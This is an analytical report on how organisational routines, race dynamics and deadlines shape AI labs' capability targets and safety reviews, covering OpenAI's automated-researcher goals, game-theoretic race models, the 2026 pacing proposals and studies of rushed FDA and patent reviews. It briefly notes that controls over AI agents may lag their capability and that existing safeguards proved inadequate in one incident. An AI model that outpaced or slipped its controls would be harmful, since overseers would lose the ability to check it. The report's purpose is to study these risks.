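Eden uses the term "organisational frame" for the way an organisation decides what counts as a problem and what a solution must look like. The historian Thomas Hughes, discussing her book, says the government's damage experts saw the world through a "blast frame". Once an organisation has a frame, it recruits people and builds methods to fit it. In *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006), she calls the results "knowledge-laden organizational routines", meaning procedures with built-in assumptions about which facts matter.

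*City on Fire* (Eden, 2004) concludes that ignoring fire damage let military planners demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than they needed. Suppose a plan requires the destruction of six factories, and the blast from one warhead would reach only two of them. A planner who counts only blast would ask for three warheads, even if fire from the first would burn down all six factories.

Hughes suggested both that planners found mass fire too horrible to think about and that they feared the public would. Eden had already considered these explanations, and she found no particular sensitivity about fire among the military and no fear that the calculations would become public. She accepts that more research on senior Air Force officers might change this conclusion.

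She also describes a briefing on the war plan where someone in the audience asked how many people it would kill. The officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and carried on. The briefing reported percentages of targets destroyed, and nobody was supposed to question its basic premises.

Physics Today's review of *Whole World on Fire* objects that the physicist Hans Bethe had published maps of the effects of nuclear explosions in 1950, and points out that the reach of the blast depends on the height of the explosion. The point about height weakens Eden's opening example, in which a bomb explodes at ground level, because that reduces the blast and so favours fire in the comparison. But Bethe's maps make it harder to explain why planners left fire out of their plans, because they suggest that ignorance was not the reason.

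The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson objected that Eden takes sides in a scientific dispute. She relies on Theodore Postol and Harold Brode, physicists who thought planners could predict fire from large weapons in or near cities about as well as blast. Another group, who modelled fire on a smaller scale, disagreed. Eden replied that the physicists had convinced her and that she had knowingly treated an open political dispute as scientifically settled. Her explanation depends partly on this judgement, because leaving fire out was a reasonable technical choice if nobody could predict it. But the Pentagon came close to including fire in the early 1990s before deciding against it in 1992, which suggests that some insiders thought the calculation was possible.

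Fire may not be the only effect left out in this way. In a survey of research on the effects of nuclear weapons, Frankel writes that social, psychological and political consequences are even harder to quantify and have never interested the agencies that pay for research. As a result, official assessments tend to underestimate what a nuclear conflict would do.

### Allison's model of government by routine

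Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, offers a broader theory of how routines affect decisions. In his organisational-process model, a government is a set of organisations that mostly follow their existing procedures, and its leaders can choose only among those procedures. This could explain why the Soviet Union built its missile sites in Cuba in its usual pattern. In the main criticism of Allison's work, *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) argues that he was wrong to expect simple rules to produce simple, predictable behaviour. Chess, for example, has few rules but an enormous number of possible games. A formula that calculates each decision from the previous one can also behave erratically. If each new value is 3.7 × x × (1 − x), where x is the previous value, then starting from 0.4 gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444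 and so on without settling down. Knowing a lab's rule for setting targets might therefore not be enough to predict them.

### OpenAI's two dated goals

Three claims from these cases could also apply to AI labs: the people who supply a technology help write its requirements, organisations tend to require what they already measure, and a requirement can remain after the reason for it is gone. These are still hypotheses about AI labs, which MacKenzie, Eden and Allison did not study.

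OpenAI has published two capability targets with dates. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented plans for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The ambition predates these targets, and The Information described self-improving AI as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

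The goals seem to have affected what people at OpenAI worked on. Six months before the first deadline, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* cited an MIT Technology Review report that the company had refocused all its research on building an AI researcher.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal, according to its own measurements. The company defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The 2028 system would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

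### Do suppliers help write the requirement?

OpenAI is largely both the supplier and the customer of its AI research intern. Pachocki leads the research that has to produce the system, and OpenAI's researchers are its first users. OpenAI set the goal, defined it, built the system, measured the result and announced success. A missile guidance laboratory at least had to persuade one of the armed services to buy its work.

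Any company that sets its own research goals would fit this description, so it is a weak test of MacKenzie's argument. A better test would be whether researchers proposed an intern because they already expected to have one by September 2026. An outsider would need internal forecasts from before the livestream to find out. *Research acceleration* does not explain how OpenAI chose either date.

The definition also left OpenAI some freedom. The article relaying MIT Technology Review's report described the promised intern as able to run experiments "autonomously" and make small discoveries, while OpenAI's September definition describes an intern that works under human direction. The article may have paraphrased the promise loosely, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its requirement, but it does show that the requirement depends heavily on who defines "intern".

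Public benchmarks are published sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A team that knows its model is improving quickly at coding has a reason to propose a coding benchmark as the goal for the next launch. Managers who agree may think they have set a demanding target, even though the team chose one it expects to meet.

### Do labs require what they already measure?

OpenAI's first goal does not fit this claim well. The company chose a broad description, "research intern", and then had to work out how to measure it. If it had chosen the goal for convenience, it could have used a number it already tracked, such as lines of code.

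The claim better fits the judgement of whether OpenAI had met the goal. Much of the published evidence covers things that are easy to count. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, and the median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI warns that counts like the amount of code are hard to interpret because nobody knows how closely they track research progress.

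OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded, using an AI system to classify the results. The published success rates exclude tasks where the outcome was uncertain. This is a sensible way to get reliable figures, but it resembles the treatment of nuclear fire because it leaves out the work that is hardest to judge. Research produces many uncertain results, such as an idea that looks promising but may lead nowhere. OpenAI also notes that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are shorter than the few days of work in its definition of an intern, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

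OpenAI was more open about these limits than the war planners were about fire, but none of its headline figures separates safety research from other research. The figures show how much work agents do for each researcher. OpenAI says it cannot assume that the methods for controlling those agents will improve at the same rate, and the figures do not show whether they are doing so.

Benchmarks should fit this claim best, since they give a manager who wants a better coding assistant a ready-made measure of "better" and let a lab compare itself with rivals. But the benchmark scores in a launch announcement show only what the lab chose to advertise, and it may have picked the most flattering results after training. To show that the scores were goals, a researcher would need planning documents from before the training run, which labs do not normally publish.

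### Do requirements outlive their reasons?

Air Force planners focused on blast when they planned precision bombing, and they kept that focus even after they had weapons that could burn down a city. OpenAI's goals are too recent to test in the same way. The company said it had met the first one less than a year after announcing it.

OpenAI's 2028 goal may provide a test of whether targets outlive their purpose, because the company's circumstances have already changed. It paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In September it wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. In the same post it repeated the March 2028 date, said it was making "strong progress", and said it would slow or stop development if it could not make a system safe enough. OpenAI still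 gives reasons for the goal, including that an automated researcher could work on safety, so keeping the date does not show that the target has outlived its purpose. Keeping the date after abandoning those reasons would be evidence that it had.

OpenAI's use of computing power in August shows how research can continue when a company restricts part of it. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, computing power for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI says that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

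MacKenzie warns that "natural" in this context can mean either that people do something as a matter of course or that the technology develops by its own laws, and that readers easily slip from one meaning to the other. He argues that technical change has momentum, but never "of its own". At OpenAI, researchers looked for other uses for the chips, but the company could have told them to leave some idle or use them for safety work.

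Once every leading model scores near the maximum on a benchmark, the test no longer helps anyone choose between them. A lab might still require a high score because that requirement was in last year's launch plan and because a drop would look bad.

### Customers and scientific opportunity

Labs may choose targets for simpler reasons, perhaps because customers want certain abilities or researchers see that something has become possible. Both explanations fit OpenAI's research intern. The company's researchers adopted coding agents quickly during 2026. Several teams that held help sessions saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements. People don't usually rely on a tool every day just because management set a target for it. An automated researcher would also be valuable to any lab that could build one, whatever its routines.

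Customer demand can also explain why labs set benchmark goals. If customers compare models by their coding scores, a lab that aims for a high score is responding to its customers, even if the test is a poor measure of what they need.

MacKenzie accepts that the market limits how far insiders can follow their own preferences. In his history of automated machine tools in the United States, David Noble describes managers who favoured designs that gave them more control over skilled workers, and he concludes that capitalists cared about control more than profit. MacKenzie replies that a firm that did this would shrink or fail unless something protected it from competition. Many American toolmakers lost out to Japanese rivals that cared less about control, and military funding had arguably protected them until then. AI labs also receive large sums from investors before they have to show a profit,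 which may let them pursue targets that their customers have not asked for.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If customer demand determines targets, a lab should drop a target when customers lose interest in it. If scientific opportunity determines them, new targets should follow research breakthroughs. If labs behave like MacKenzie's supercomputer designers, targets should follow the rate of progress that everyone in the industry expects, and a lab that falls behind should push its staff to catch up, even if no customer has complained.

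## Mathematical models of competition between AI developers

A lab that has fallen behind can try to catch up by cutting its safety review, and its rivals can then cut theirs to stay ahead. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when this is likely. Game-theoretic models leave out most of what happens inside a lab, including its routines, so they explain the pressure on a lab better than they predict its response.

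### The race model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety (c − s), so choosing more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins.

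| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | The highest possible capability; when it is large, skill matters more than taking risks |
| s | The safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity: how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |
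| Δ | The leader's lead in capability over the second team |

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, this assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. If it ruined only the team that caused it, a team that was behind would have more reason to hold back.

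Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the second team holds back, the leader wins, and the second team can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To win instead, it has to make up the lead by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so it can expect slightly less than s − Δ. Holding back is at least as good when

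s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 without being overtaken. At that level, the second team expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from holding back and slightly less than 0.2 from overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team would expect 0.3 from holding back and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader would prefer to be completely safe, but competition leaves it with a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

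Armstrong and colleagues show little working for this result. The algebra supports it as the highest safety the leader can maintain, but other outcomes are also stable. If the second team has dropped to zero safety, the leader must lower its own safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and then neither team gains by changing its choice alone. The report's risk figures for teams that know each other's capabilities are therefore optimistic.

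### More teams and more information

The report compares teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

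The first row comes from considering a team that cuts safety by a small amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting an equally careful rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so cutting safety lowers its expected payoff by less.

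When all teams know each other's capability, extra teams make the race closer. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so with μ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. As an exception, extra teams can reduce risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

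Knowing more can raise the risk because a team can then judge whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead. A team that knows it is 0.05 behind can work out how much safety it would have to give up to take the lead, and the leader must cut its own safety to discourage it. In the two-team example, teams that know nothing already choose complete safety, so information can only raise the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that catastrophe becomes more likely as the number of competing labs grows. In the model, each lab chooses how much computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but each lab considers only the harm to itself. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. The chance of catastrophe in that period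 is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the numbers.

### When labs can hold back

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out five conditions that make labs more likely to cooperate on safety. The conditions are that labs trust each other to cooperate (high trust), that they gain a lot if everyone is careful (shared upside), that a careful lab loses little if its rival is careless (low exposure), that a careless lab gains little over a careful one (low advantage), and that everyone does badly if everyone is careless (shared downside). The paper recommends correcting the belief that labs' interests conflict more than they do.

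*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models competition between AI developers as a race game. In a simple version, two teams each either always take precautions or never do. If both take precautions, each can expect 59 points. If only one does, it can expect 5.4 points, while the other gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster. If neither does, they get 68 points each if they avoid disaster.

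If carelessness leads to disaster 70% of the time, a team facing a careful rival expects 59 points for being careful and about 36 for being careless. Against a careless rival, it expects 5.4 points for being careful and about 20 for being careless. Each team therefore does best by copying the other, as it does whenever the risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%. At lower risks, a team does better by being careless whatever its rival does, and at higher risks by being careful.

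Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave a common description of the labs' position, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the game modelled here, that is true only when the risk is below 52%. In the middle range of risk, a lab that trusted its rival to be careful would want to be careful too, so trust could change the outcome even if the payoffs stayed the same.

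The harmful effect of information also depends on how the race works. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. In their model, safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. If either firm exceeds that level, both face a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

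Let the firms' top speed be 1 and let the safe level rise at speed g. Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe level, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and they race when the rate of disaster is lower than this. A firm that races alone increases its profit growth by (1 − g)α. When the rate of disaster is higher than this, keeping to the safe level is better even if the rival races. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When the rate of disaster is between them, both racing and keeping to the safe level are equilibria.

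Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model. If its rival takes six months to notice and g is 0.5, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can last only if this delay is short enough. Firms therefore find it easier to hold back when they know more about each other, which reverses the earlier conclusion. Racing remains an equilibrium too, though, so openness doesn't guarantee restraint.

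So information is dangerous when it arrives just before a single decision, but useful when a lab can still respond to what it learns. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports a related finding from earlier research, that publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

Even a severe danger may not slow a race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms that stop may still face the danger from technology they have already built. In that case, they have a reason to stop only if going further would increase the danger, so a high but constant risk gives them no reason to stop.

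### How realistic are the assumptions?

Safety work takes labs time and computing power, as OpenAI's new monitoring shows. But a commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in September 2026. He said labs have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product.

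He is probably right about faults that customers notice, such as a coding agent that deletes files. But customers can't easily see whether a lab has reduced the chance of a rare catastrophe, so the assumption that safety work slows a lab down fits work on that risk better. Labs may also use better safety as a reason to go faster. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power that three labs use for safety is raised from 5% to 25%, they increase their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also held back capability research.

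The assumption that the winner takes everything is weaker, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing models at the same time and customers can switch. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams earn money from intermediate products throughout the race, and faster teams earn more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a number, W, between 0 and 1. A country that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so coming first brings no advantage when W is 0. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to choose a moratorium.

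Gan's baseline also leaves the losing labs with something. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with a third if all three are level. If an early lead counted for half as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. The practical value of a lead depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. If it can, a lead of a few months might keep growing, and the race would be more like the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

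The models also treat each lab as one person who knows how safe its AI is and chooses that level deliberately. NASA's managers never chose a level of O-ring safety this way, and a lab could likewise become less safe through a series of small approvals, even without a close rival. A lab's staff may also have different goals. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing labs, many of them leaders in the race, signed a letter about slowing AI development.

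### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

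Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the signatories' comments, described in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, show little agreement. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

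Amodei went further in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety research could keep up. He cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. The first of his three steps was ongoing embedded assessment by independent evaluators, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. He also asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea.

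These proposals resemble the remedy in the 2013 report, which suggested building trust, merging teams and agreeing to move away from a dangerous equilibrium. The main difference is that the 2026 labs would remain separate competitors, so they would need evaluators to check on each other. In the 2013 model, revealing each lab's capabilities to its rivals could make the race more dangerous. But Fudenberg and Koh expect evaluators to help, because a lab that secretly sped up would lose its head start. This depends on rivals learning the results quickly, so private reports to a lab's own management would help much less.

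The models differ on whether a voluntary agreement would last. It would not last in Gan's model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. If one of three labs slowed to the level that would be best for all three, the other two would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a binding rule would achieve. The labs in Gan's model choose one research level and keep it for the whole race, so they can't threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows that threat, which can make an agreement last when the risk is high enough.

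On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race.

### Antitrust law and other objections

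The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to reduce output. A promise by rival labs to develop new models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Holland & Knight, a law firm, says existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in September, alleging that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow development.

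Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the labs had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed shared safety procedures and let slower releases follow. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed something closer to this, with pauses that begin when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are legal.

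A European case shows why regulators might still be suspicious. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Labs that agreed on a common safety standard could likewise treat the minimum as a maximum, and no lab would gain customers by exceeding it.

Some critics think the proposals are meant to protect incumbents. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", although they still want safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, since a limit on speed would help whoever was already ahead. But an agreement made out of self-interest could still be useful. In every model here the labs care only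 about their own payoffs, and some of them still gain from holding back.

Another objection is that rivals abroad would carry on. The letter accepts this and asks for an international effort. Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, so it probably overestimates the benefit of a binding rule on three American labs if labs elsewhere are close behind.

The deepest disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Gan's main results assume a 75% chance at full speed, but Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, a shared rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing a low enough risk prefer to race even if they could trust each other to slow down. But that preference is based only on the firms' profits. People outside the labs would bear most of the harm from a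 catastrophe, so the risk could be unacceptable to them even if it is too small to make the firms slow down.

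## Statistical studies and field experiments on deadlines, competition and paid reviewers

A game-theoretic model can show that a reviewer who is hurried or needs the customer's money has a reason to be lenient. Economists and political scientists have tested whether real reviewers behave this way by studying thousands of decisions about drugs, patents, cars and factories. None of these studies is about AI, so how far each applies to a lab depends on whether the lab's reviewers have similar discretion, whether anyone can later tell that a decision was wrong, and whether the reviewers gain by approving.

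### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others, and Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten in 1997. If the FDA missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

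Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems once on sale than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the comparison group consisted of exceptions, and whatever made those drugs unusual might also explain why they had fewer safety problems.

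Carpenter admitted some of the mistakes the FDA had found, said that the FDA's own records also contained errors, and published new figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, compared with 5% for the others. That is about 13 of the 88 drugs, whereas a 5% rate would have produced four or five. The conclusion still held after the correction, but it depends on a small number of drugs.

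In a follow-up with more data, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. That likelihood fell sharply after the deadline. There was no such peak in the sixth month before Congress imposed deadlines. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak also moved to the tenth month, which makes it hard to explain the peak by anything other than the deadline.

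Among 337 drugs approved after 1992, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label. If 5% of other drugs received one, about 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline would. Drugs approved near a deadline also had 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, but withdrawals are rare, and the study's standard error is compatible with anything from about 1.5 to 32 times.

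The main objection is that drugs were not randomly chosen to be decided just before the deadline. A drug with confusing trial results might take reviewers until the last week and also turn out to be dangerous. The researchers controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience, and they compared closely matched drugs. They acknowledge that this does not remove differences they could not measure.

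They suggest this is because deadlines do the most harm to the last steps of a review. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish drug labels at the end, and that deadlines made it harder to consult outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. There was weaker evidence that this was especially true of drugs approved right before the deadline, since the result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

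This is the best evidence that deadlines shorten review at the expense of safety. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has comparable discretion, since it can ask for more tests much as the FDA can wait for more data. OpenAI's last steps also include writing the Safeguards Report and the system card. The pressure to approve may be even stronger at a lab, because the FDA could meet its deadline by turning a drug down, but reviewers at a lab can't meet a launch date by refusing the launch. However, executives can postpone a launch date they chose themselves, whereas the FDA could not change a deadline set by Congress.

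Review errors are harder to count at an AI lab than at the FDA. The FDA publishes warnings and withdrawals, and doctors report when patients are harmed. Researchers might count how often a lab withdrew a model or tightened its safeguards after release, but a careful lab that kept looking for problems would then appear worse than one that ignored them.

### Patent examiners with less time

US patent examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner can reject it only by finding a reason to. An examiner with less time to search for earlier inventions is less likely to find one that justifies rejection.

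In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed individual patent examiners through promotions. The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster as they rise, so each promotion cuts their time for an application by about 10 to 15%, and those at the top grade get roughly half as long as those at the bottom. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The extra patents were of below-average quality.

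The study drew on 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at grade 14 of the government pay scale granted patents at a 29% higher rate than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling the time for every application would lower the Patent Office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This estimate is less certain than the finding about promotions, because it assumes that examiners would respond to a large increase in time as they did to a series of small cuts.

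The main rival explanation is that examiners grant more patents as they gain experience. Earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that more experienced examiners do grant more, as noted on Written Description (2014), a patent law blog whose author discussed the paper at a conference. Following the same examiners over time rules out the possibility that lenient examiners stay in the job longer. It does not by itself separate the effect of experience from that of review time, since both change during a career. But experience builds up gradually, while the time limit drops on the day of promotion, so a sudden rise in grants at that point suggests that review time matters. Senior examiners also work with less supervision, which could also raise the grant rate.

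The study bears on two of the mechanisms, shorter review and the burden of proof. A tester looking for dangerous abilities in an AI model is in a similar position to a patent examiner. If the tester finds nothing, the model usually counts as below the capability threshold, and a shorter search finds less. OpenAI's rules partly correct for this by treating test results as a lower bound, and with Astra, the company acted because it could not rule out Critical abilities. If a lab always acted on that basis, shorter testing would make its decisions stricter, because testers could rule out less.

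Patent examiners don't earn a commission on the patents they grant, but the Patent Office has a financial incentive to grant patents when its income falls short. Frakes and Wasserman later proposed changing its fees for this reason. An AI lab has a much larger stake in approval, so if the rest of the comparison holds, the patent results may understate the effect of short reviews there. They may also overstate it, because examiners work largely alone, while a lab can assign more people to a single model when time is short.

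### Workplace injuries and earnings forecasts

Companies listed on a stock exchange report their profits every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts of those profits. Missing a forecast can lower a company's share price. eBay's fell 22% when its profit for the fourth quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether trying to avoid such a miss makes workplaces more dangerous. They combined official injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the financial accounts of 868 firms, yielding more than 35,000 yearly observations of individual workplaces. Because they could not observe pressure directly, they looked for firms that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. Earlier research had found that such firms often adjust their spending or accounts to meet the forecast.

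*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms that just met their earnings forecasts had injury rates roughly 12% higher than others. Their median was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, against 3.69 elsewhere. Two patterns suggest why. In the firms that just met their forecasts, injuries rose when employees produced more and when the firm made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes safety training and oversight. *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, in UCLA Anderson Review, reports about 1% more injuries for every 10% increase in output per employee.

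A firm could also fit this pattern without cutting corners on purpose. If orders surge, employees work longer hours, injuries go up, and the extra sales may put the firm just above its forecast. The researchers also can't see safety budgets, because companies report them together with other overheads. The injury gap was smaller where injuries cost the firm more, as in states with high insurance premiums for injured workers or in firms with many government contracts, which can depend on a good safety record. It was also smaller in heavily unionised industries. A surge in orders doesn't explain these differences very well.

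Other researchers have found similar results for different harms. A 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues found that toxic emissions were 15% higher when American firms were close to their earnings forecasts, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Raghunandan (2021) found that firms that just met or beat forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to underpay workers illegally. These studies identify pressure in the same way, so any flaw in that method would affect all of them. A 2023 study avoided this problem by looking at companies targeted by short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall. Injury rates were 10% higher at those companies.

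### AI labs on the stock market

In November 2026 IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their flotation price, so Anthropic already answers to stock-market investors, as do Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. If the earnings research applies to these companies, the danger to review is greatest near the end of a quarter in which a lab is close to its forecast. Management could bring a launch forward to count its revenue in that quarter, or postpone an expensive round of tests until the next one. Either would shorten review, although an earnings forecast is a looser deadline than the FDA's.

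This pressure would vary between labs. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so one model launch is unlikely to decide whether it meets its forecast. A company that sells little except AI models depends more on each launch. But investors in a fast-growing lab may care more about revenue than about a cent of profit, in which case the lab would please them much more by launching early than by cutting its safety budget.

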